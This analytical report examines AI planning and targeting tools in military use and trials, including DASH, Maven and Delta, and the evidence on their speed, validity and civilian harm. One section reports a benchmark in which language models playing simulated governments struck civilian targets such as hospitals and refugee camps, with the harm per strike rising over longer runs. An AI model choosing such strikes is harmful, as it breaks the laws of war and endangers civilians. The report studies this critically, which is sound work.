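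The main weakness is how the simulated enemy behaves. Enemy platoons keep to their routes however the fighting goes, and they drive past any box that has no defenders in it. The search therefore finds the best answer to one enemy plan, which it is given in advance. That answer may fail badly if the enemy goes somewhere else, just as sending all four reserve units to North may. The victory of seven platoons over 16 is best read as what a defender could achieve if it knew the enemy's timetable. The team also judged the plans with the same simulator that had selected them, and did not compare them with plans by human officers.

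Testing each placement against several enemy plans would help, but with ten plans, a search that now takes under eight minutes would take 76 minutes on the same computer. Someone would also still have to come up with the ten plans.

### Drafting with a language model

An early system of the second type was COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory presented in 2024. The commander supplies the mission as text and images, and the model's instructions include military doctrine. The model returns plans within seconds and revises them when the commander comments. The researchers tested it in a version of the video game *StarCraft II* adapted for military scenarios, where it produced sound plans faster than programs trained by trial and error. Drinkall describes the measures as speed, strategic alignment and responsiveness to the commander's input. Good results in a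 game don't show that the plans would work outside it, because a game records exactly where every unit is and how strong it is.

More recently, Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, proposed dividing the work among several models. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its Agency for Defense Development. Their inputs are the written order from higher headquarters, maps, weather, data on friendly units and live reports from reconnaissance. The design has five steps:

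1. A language model reads the order and extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose and the constraints. It also looks for tasks that the order implies without stating them, such as securing the road that leads to an objective.
2. Other models process video, speech and text from reconnaissance, and the system merges their results into a map of the enemy.
3. The system generates several possible plans for each side.
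4. A simulation plays each friendly plan against the most likely enemy plan.
5. The system ranks the friendly plans by chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and explains where each one does well or badly.

The second step estimates the positions of enemy units the drones have not seen. A model combines the drones' observations with the terrain and the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. Intelligence officers make similar inferences by hand. But the method works worst against an enemy who departs from doctrine, as one seeking surprise may do. It could also magnify a deception. If software at the river detects bridging trucks opposite North and adds the infantry and guns that would normally accompany them under enemy doctrine, a few decoys could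 put a whole imaginary force on the map. The simulation in the fourth step might then treat that force as real.

Park and colleagues argue that current AI can generate all the possible plans if it has good data on routes, the enemy and friendly forces. They report no test of this, and they list data availability, validation and robustness among the remaining problems. They say mission analysis, the first step, needs the most precision because a mistake there affects everything that follows. For example, a model might misread "delay the enemy for a day" as "hold until relieved" and write an otherwise competent plan for the wrong operation.

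Thunderforge, a US military planning project, uses language models to draft plans and orders, then automatically wargames the resulting courses of action. According to Drinkall, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the work to a team of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. The first planned users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The reported 36% time saving is the vendor's own figure. Even if accurate, it doesn't show whether the plans were as good as those staff officers would have written without the system.

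### The Air Force trials and DASH 2

The most detailed public results from trials with military personnel come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 specific choices, and that each sprint deals with one small part of the process. In DASH 2, programmers from six unnamed companies and one Air Force team spent two weeks writing software in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. As they worked, battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks, tested the software and criticized it.

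In the first DASH, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a scenario using only their existing tools and training, then worked through a similar one with the new software. People usually do better the second time they meet a type of problem, so this order mixes the effect of the software with that of practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the two.

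DASH 2, held in July 2025, tested software that recommends the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target, so its results apply only indirectly to moving reserve units. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to the same official account, the software was about as accurate as people, and one vendor could have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90% by changing one algorithm.

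Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that the software's plans weren't necessarily all viable. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He expected that people would have to check and adjust the plans for the foreseeable future.

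The two accounts are compatible, since people make mistakes too. But "on par" is reassuring only if the people did well, and the official account includes no score for them. At 70% validity, 300 options for one problem would include about 90 invalid ones, which take time to find.

The speed figures are also hard to reconcile, though all the officials agree that the software was much faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Claude recalled that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make the software about 120 times faster. Claude also counted ten plans from the software and three from people, far short of a thirtyfold increase. The officials may have been measuring different things, such as a single recommendation and a complete answer.

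Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message, which suggested that the Air Force could organize its data better. Companies also had trouble combining the various sources into one dataset.

Software can help with reconnaissance by suggesting options from outside the user's training. One participant, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, said his first thought when something needed investigating was to send an aircraft such as the RC-135, but a space-based sensor might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Such suggestions can be useful even if some are wrong, provided the user knows enough to reject those.

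### DASH 3

The third trial, in September 2025, came closer to the commander's problem at the river because the tools had to produce whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that six companies and one military team built tools for operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems included finding new bases for aircraft, a form of force allocation. The tools could produce plans in under a minute that accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. The best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

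Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the comparison had many caveats (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*). The organizers deliberately put the operators under time pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Because the experiment was unclassified, everyone worked with approximations of the networks and performance data that the operators normally used.

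People and software received the same briefing material, about 20 pages ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. But the company behind the 97% score had first standardized the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. A headquarters would have to repeat at least some of that work whenever the information changed, and the fuel and ammunition reports that a real staff receives would need a lot of preparing.

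The 97% is also the score of the best tool out of seven, while the 48% covers the human plans in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives scores for the other six tools or the number of plans the judges assessed. The highest of seven scores tends to overstate how good the winner is, because the winner often did well partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole 49-point gap, but a commander who bought one of the other tools might get much less than 97%.

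The trial didn't show whether the weather problem Claude described after DASH 2 had been solved. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organizers introduced effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons away from cloud.

Ohlund said the team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output that a language model presents as fact. According to Breaking Defense, giving a model a clearly defined set of data checked by people is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations. Ohlund still considered them a risk, particularly with models that have not learned military jargon and abbreviations.

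Viability is also a weak test of a plan. At the river, (2,1,1), (3,1,0) and (4,0,0) might all pass as viable if the units have the fuel and the roads are open, but their outcomes differ greatly if the attack comes at South. A tool could score 100% for viability and still recommend the worst of the three.

A commander needs only one good plan. If a staff writes three plans and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, there is an 86% chance that at least one will be. The staff still has to recognize which one it is, and if three people share the same misunderstanding, their plans may all fail. Still, a headquarters with time to write and compare several plans is probably at less of a disadvantage than "97 against 48" implies.

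First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. If the plans are a starting point, the most useful measure would be their quality after people had corrected them, together with the total time taken, but neither account reports this. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan, so saving 18 minutes on it doesn't mean that the orders go out 18 minutes earlier.

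### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools in a trial called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. According to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the first tool recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the forces or weapons suited to each action, and the third added the support they would need and produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation used tools from three different teams, which exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. This arrangement would let a headquarters replace one weak tool without buying a new system.

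Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, estimated that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software it could finish five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression, and the team had also had a week's practice by then, so the gain can't all be attributed to the software. Henley gives no viability score. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in July that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results.

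A score for the whole chain would be especially useful because errors can build up along it. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. If each is right 97% of the time, all three are right 91% of the time. People could catch mistakes between the steps, but each added check uses some of the time the tools save.

Another DASH followed in July 2026. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, Henley's September account for the U.S. Air Force, says that teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to generate courses of action. The scenarios included logistics and rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) that changed during the run. Software measured each run as it happened, so operators and vendors could see at once whether a tool had helped. The account doesn't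 give those measurements, so the 97% from September 2025 remains the latest viability score in the Air Force's accounts of the series. Language models have improved considerably since then, and today's tools may well do better, but no published score from the newer trials confirms it.

Ohlund said the July trial focused on game theory and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to the choice between (2,1,1) and (4,0,0) than a problem with one right weapon is, and their answers are harder to mark as right or wrong.

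### Where language models go wrong

A language model that drafts plans has to apply doctrine correctly, often on a closed network that can't reach the most capable models. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system for such a network. It searches military manuals for relevant passages and gives them to a small language model on a laptop-class computer. The researchers compared the system with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts on a ten-question multiple-choice quiz about a manual for identifying radars and other electronic equipment. The analysts could consult the manual.

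Three of the four analysts got all ten questions right, and the fourth got eight. They took between 15 and 42 minutes. The system got eight right in 7.1 minutes when it gave answers without reasons. When the researchers asked for a short justification with each answer, which a person would use to check the software, the same model still got eight right but took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. A smaller model's score fell from seven to five when it had to justify its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early error in the written reasoning led the model to a wrong choice.

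With four people and ten questions, the results are only a rough indication, and the quiz tested knowledge rather than planning. The analysts separately wrote a reconnaissance report without AI and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, but the team hasn't yet tested whether the system makes that job easier. The three models are small and far behind the best ones available in late 2026, but they are still relevant to a headquarters that has to work offline with whatever computer it can carry.

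A model that knows the rules may not follow them over a long operation. Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark tested this with simulated air conflicts. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six invented countries, all run by the same language model. In every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, serve both soldiers and civilians. Each of three models ran 30 simulations, set in three regions.

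| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth |

The civilian targets included hospitals and refugee camps, and deliberately attacking them violates the laws of war. Each simulation had 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4% of the total. A random sample of 20 choices from all of Llama's simulations would have a 76% chance of containing no civilian strike. A short acceptance test could therefore pass a model that chooses an unlawful strike in most long runs.

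The models' strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures are useful for comparing strikes, not for predicting real casualties. Drinkall also cites research in which models that did well on single questions became inconsistent over longer exchanges, and small early errors spread. A planning tool that revises the same plan throughout the day could have this problem even if its first draft was sound.

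The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region. Llama and Gemini were the only two models that differed significantly from each other in civilian strikes.

The benchmark does not measure how often a military planning tool would recommend an unlawful attack. The models acted as governments rather than as advisers to a commander, no person approved their choices, and the list explicitly offered them civilian targets. There were no human players for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their rates could be higher or lower. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Payne in which more recent models played opposing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and conclude from it that such models can respond strategically to an adversary. Leading a country through a crisis differs from placing battalions, so a planning tool built on those models would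 need its own test.

### Enemies who adapt and live reconnaissance

None of the published results from these planning trials shows how a plan fared after an enemy had seen it and adapted. In the Swedish trial, the enemy kept to its roads. The DASH scores cover the number of options, the minutes taken and the share of plans that judges considered viable. An officer described the DASH 2 scenario to DefenseScoop as a generic contest between red and blue, but the results don't include who won.

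The software could look better or worse against an enemy who adapts. A tool that needs a minute to write a new plan can respond to a surprise while a staff that needs 19 minutes is still working on the old plan. But software that tends to give the same answer in similar situations is easier to predict, especially for an enemy who has captured a copy or built something similar. Human staffs have habits too, and only a trial against an opponent free to adapt would show whether the software's habits or the staff's are easier to exploit.

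The trials also don't show how well the tools plan from live reconnaissance. In DASH 3, the winning tool had carefully prepared data, and the Swedish program received the enemy's routes and timings as facts. A drone feed would miss some vehicles, count others twice and include decoys. If the software detects only 14 of 20 trucks, a plan to stop 14 might pass every check for fuel, timing and routes, and a judge who didn't know about the other six would call it viable.

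A more demanding trial could give the tool live tracks from real drones, errors included, and judge its plans against the enemy's true positions. An opposing commander would also have drones and be free to react. Some crews would start with the software and others without it, and the organizers would record which side held the ground, what losses it took, and how long each plan took. The US Army's large training centres already have much of what this requires, since they keep full-time opposing forces and record where vehicles go during exercises.

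## Systems that militaries use today

Armed forces already use software in combat to find vehicles in drone video, merge those sightings with other reports and rank the weapons that could hit a target. The Maven Smart System, a US platform built mainly by the data company Palantir, does most of these tasks. Ukraine's Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield, does some of them. According to public accounts, neither recommends where a commander should put reserve units, though classified versions may do more.

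| Link of the chain | Publicly documented position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing where aircraft look | Demonstrations, and US Air Force software in development |
| Finding and labelling vehicles | In service (Maven, Delta) |
| Merging reports on one map | In service (Maven, Delta) |
| Estimating what the enemy intends | Some help from language models in Maven, with no published test |
| Matching a weapon to a target | In service (Maven) |
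| Recommending where to move forces | No documented use in Maven or Delta |
| Drafting courses of action | Trials such as DASH, and a reported function of Maven |
| Approving and sending orders | People approve strikes, and Maven can then send the fire orders |

### Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software do the first review of drone video that analysts had no time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the backlog with commercial satellite images. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

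Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. US forces were already using the software by then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, cites the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* as reporting that it arrived in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in December 2017.

The first models performed poorly in unfamiliar places. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's version of Shabibi's article, cites Manson's figures that detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. "Accuracy" here could mean precision or recall. The figures are also about eight years old, so they don't describe today's models.

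"Maven" now refers to two things. Project Maven is the whole programme, including the models that recognize objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where staff see the results and act on them. The platform also takes in satellite images, intelligence reports, troop records and supply data. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. These figures are his rough estimate, but they help explain why a shared map might save so much work even if it recommends nothing.

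CSIS describes how a strike proceeds in the Pentagon's public demonstrations:

1. A model finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it.
2. The user selects the target, and the software shows which aircraft or weapons nearby could strike it.
3. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can also propose and rank the candidates.
4. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
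5. Reconnaissance feeds show the result.

Analysts are responsible for checking the labels, and the software passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval. The software recommends which weapon to use after a person has accepted that the object in the yellow box is a target.

Language models have extended Maven towards the middle of the chain. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. At the river, they might detect that trucks have gathered behind North three nights in a row. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield and received proposed courses of action, but the scenario was invented and the video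 showed planned functions. There are no published scores for Maven's courses of action like those from the DASH trials.

An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without giving a measurement to support it.

The model inside the system is also changing. Anthropic's Claude supplied the language functions until a contract dispute in 2026, in which the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models within weeks. Palantir says its software works with many models, but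 a new model may make different mistakes, so a headquarters would have to repeat any tests of the system's plans.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice, developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding, choosing and firing at targets. The exercises progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. The first experiment, in August 2020, went badly, but developers revised the software in 90-day cycles alongside the soldiers who used it. For example, when soldiers reported that changing weather had made one algorithm less accurate, the developers improved the algorithm.

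*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022, but CSIS links it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The comparison covers the staff work of targeting, and its two counts may not measure the same thing. The 20 people made up a single cell, while the 2,000 seem to include everybody whose work fed the older cell. The newer cell also relied on outsiders, including at least 21 software and AI companies that helped build the system. The 2003 staff were fighting a war, while the corps was running exercises it had designed itself. Probasco doesn't say how the corps measured performance or how often either cell chose a wrong target, explaining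 that details of a system in military use are not suitable for publication. The system probably saves a lot of labour, but the evidence doesn't establish that the saving is exactly a hundredfold.

Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Twenty people who split these decisions evenly and each decided alone would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to check each decision, each person would have 36 seconds.

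### Operation Epic Fury

US forces first used the system in a large air campaign during the 2026 war with Iran, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense, 2026).

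Those totals average 342 targets a day, about a third of the pace on the first day. The first day was probably faster partly because air staffs prepare a war's opening strikes months in advance. CSIS calls the pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier count. The number of targets also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found, how many it only displayed, or how often staff rejected its proposals.

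Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. Critics doubt that a human decision means much at such speed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a concern that officers who review targets may rely too heavily on the system.

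*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This opinion doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. An investigator would need records of what the software displayed and who approved the strike to determine whether it did.

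### Matching weapons and moving forces

Maven's ranking of weapons and the problem at the river both involve working out, from the position and fuel of friendly units, which one could act in time. But a ranking of aircraft by how fast they could reach the bridging trucks does not help the commander decide whether to leave South empty.

Ammunition supply gives a better idea of how far Maven is from advising on movement, since it involves sending trucks along real roads to units that need them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divided the work of supplying Army artillery into four steps and examined what Maven could contribute in July 2026:

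| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast how much ammunition units will need | Maven holds current and developing targets | Little of the key information |
| Find out what units have left | The Army is developing better digital reports | A link from those reports to Maven |
| Write the ammunition order | Staff do this by hand | The location and readiness of supply units and stocks |
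| Plan the deliveries | Staff coordinate by voice, email and chat | A live map of usable roads and the threats to them |

Maven already keeps near-real-time information about the artillery units that fire, but it would need the same information about the units that carry ammunition. A commander would also need road-mapping tools to calculate whether a reserve unit could reach North in time, and the Army's engineers are developing some of them. The Air Force has several digital planning tools, some with AI, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none that appeared to manage the whole cycle of planning air missions.

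Cameron Stanley said in September that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Later that month, he said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at integrating its supply chains (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Both statements can be true, because a screen that lists the shells in a depot supports logistics but still leaves a supply officer to decide which trucks should take them where.

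### Release across the Marine Corps

Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. The Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems.

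The Marine Corps gave some units access to the Maven Smart System in August 2025, but only on the military's secret network. A new licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 covers every command, including the reserves, on any network its members may use. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the service told its commands to name someone to lead the rollout and promised an updated implementation plan later. The licence shows who may open an account but gives little indication of how they will use it. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before a training summit in August.

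According to Terrill, the Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. This may matter more to force allocation than the targeting tools, because a headquarters can use such reports to see where its units are and what condition they are in. If units keep the reports accurate, which a digital form doesn't guarantee, the commander at the river would be less likely to send a unit with no fuel to North.

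Outsiders may find it harder to follow Maven's next stage. On President Trump's orders, the Pentagon has rebranded the AI office that oversees Maven, and experts want the new organization to publish as much as its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### Delta, Next Generation Command and Control, and other systems

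Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on one map, which troops can open on ordinary laptops and tablets. Staff use the map to follow the enemy and coordinate attacks. A linked tool called Vezha carries live drone video, in which AI software called Avengers marks military vehicles. Delta grew out of work by Aerorozvidka, a group of Ukrainian volunteers who built and flew drones for the army. Ukraine's government formally adopted Delta in 2023.

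Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place Delta among systems that gather and sort intelligence to support military decisions, usually about targets. A Ukrainian commander in charge of the three crossings could therefore use it to see the trucks at North and pass their position to a drone crew. The commander and staff would still decide whether to move the reserve and which unit to send.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control is closer in design to what the river problem needs. Divisions have long used separate programs for intelligence, artillery, supply and movement. The Army wants to replace these with applications that it can swap in and out and that all use a common pool of data. A planning tool could then read a unit's fuel level and the enemy's position from the same place. Two divisions began working with prototypes in 2025, one from a team led by Anduril and the other from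 a team led by Lockheed Martin.

Pooling data creates security risks. An internal Army memo in September 2025 rated an early prototype as very high risk, partly because the Army could not control which users saw what. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems. An intruder who could read such a system would learn the location of all four reserve units at once, and one who could alter it might change the recommendation without tampering with a drone. Much of the project is still being built, and the Army chose nine companies to develop software for it in October 2026.

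European forces have largely joined the American system. NATO members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and the alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Probasco explains that the software can restrict data by a user's role and clearance, which lets allies share a map without sharing every source. As a result, two headquarters may see different information about the same area.

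Israel's Gospel and Lavender are targeting systems. Press investigations have described Gospel as proposing buildings to attack and Lavender as listing people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco refer to Chinese experiments with decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. These experiments are weaker evidence than Maven's use in Iran, and they don't show what Chinese commanders rely on in practice.

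### Somalia and the dispute over civilian harm

Airwars, which has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, published Shabibi's analysis on 18 November 2026 together with The Intercept. It compares the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with the two years after. The death counts are minimums, drawn from the cases Airwars documented. Bot Mutiny gives these figures from the Intercept version, from which the deaths per strike follow:

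| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher toll per strike. The evidence for that higher toll is weaker because it rests on small counts. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. Even if the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two shares perhaps one time in four.

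Shabibi (2026) concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but they can't show that Maven caused the extra deaths. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities (The Intercept, 2020), which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

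The timing makes these causes hard to separate. The new rules applied for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" period and for all of the "after" period. Comparing only those nine months with the "after" period would remove some of the effect of the rule change, but it would leave few strikes to study. The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same area and under the same rules. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so they can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths or that it contributed to many.

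A detection can affect a commander's decision even when the software recommends nothing. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. According to Manson, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as one carrying a farm labourer named Barakat and two friends home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

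If that account is right, the software worked as intended, because it detected a real vehicle. The commander could not have learned from the detection who was inside, and a better detector would only have found Barakat sooner.

The strongest argument that such tools can protect civilians concerns errors in records. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. Both writers expect a single shared record to remove version errors that could otherwise lead to civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. They also note that serious mistakes happened without these systems, including the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A screen that shows civilians, friendly troops and possible targets together might help an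 officer notice that something is wrong. This argument gives a reasonable account of how errors arise, but it doesn't show how many errors a system in service has prevented.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept article includes no reply from the Pentagon. In 2020, when asked about earlier allegations, a spokesman for US Africa Command said that the command was working with Airwars and assessing the allegations. Neither Palantir nor the spokesman addressed the comparison between the periods before and after Maven.

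Palantir and Airwars could also both be partly right, because fewer civilian deaths per strike don't guarantee fewer deaths overall. If a tool halved the deaths per strike but enabled a military to carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

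## What the commander can check, and how review fails

Suppose the screen at the river headquarters shows a recommendation to send all four reserve units to North because two aircraft have reported bridging trucks there. The screen also shows an 83% chance that the plan will hold the river. The commander can approve the move, change it, delay it or reject it. Four questions would help the commander choose, and the screen has to show different information for each.

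| Question | What the screen has to show | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the aircraft see? | Images, with the time, aircraft, camera angle, label and confidence score | Eight trucks, filmed twice, 90 minutes apart |
| Are the reports independent? | The origin of each report, and the images side by side | No, the same trucks are in the same places |
| What does the plan leave uncovered? | The units and the chance of holding at every crossing | Centre and South have no units |
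| What would change the advice? | The probability at which the recommendation switches, and the weights and unit strengths behind it | It switches below 4/5, and the corrected estimate is 2/3 |

The first row follows a list in *Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams*, by Almirao, da Silva and colleagues at MIT (2007). They imagined a team of three operators, each supervising several drones, and a mission commander who had to get a convoy through safely. Besides the details in the table, they wanted operators to be able to compare a picture with stored images and request a new one. The map would show which ground the drones had not watched and whether the radio links were working. They derived all this by analysing the tasks of a future mission, with no existing system or experts to consult, so the list is well reasoned but still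 needed testing.

The second question weakens the recommendation most. Without the duplicate report, the probability of an attack at North falls from 8/9 back to 2/3. A screen that shows only "2 reports" doesn't show the commander that one is a duplicate.

The commander's opinion may not be independent either. If the commander has watched the same video and also expects an attack at North, agreeing with the program is weak confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models when an AI recommendation helps or harms a person's judgement. It identifies two ways to improve the result: calibrating the person's trust and reducing the overlap between what the person and the AI know. The commander could reduce the overlap by calling a patrol on the river bank, but not by replaying the video.

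Given these answers, approving the move would leave two crossings empty on the basis of one sighting. The commander could instead send two units to one crossing and one to each of the others. Delaying the move would allow time for a look from another angle, and holding back only the fourth unit would reduce the risk of arriving late. Rejecting the plan outright would leave all four units on the road behind the river, which alone would not protect any crossing.

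Whatever the commander decides, someone also has to correct the input. If the software still counts two reports, it will propose the same move at its next update, and a tired commander may approve it the third time it appears.

### How much of the decision the software makes

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation in 1978. The best-known wording comes from a paper that Sheridan wrote with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. In condensed form, the levels are:

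1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that one if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
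10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The screen at the river is at level 4 if the staff write the orders themselves, and at level 5 if the commander's approval sends them. The commander is still in the loop at level 5, because no order goes out without approval. At level 6 the commander is only on the loop, because the system sends the order unless the commander vetoes it in time. The difference matters most when the commander is busy. A commander who misses three veto periods in ten at level 6 lets three moves in ten go ahead unreviewed.

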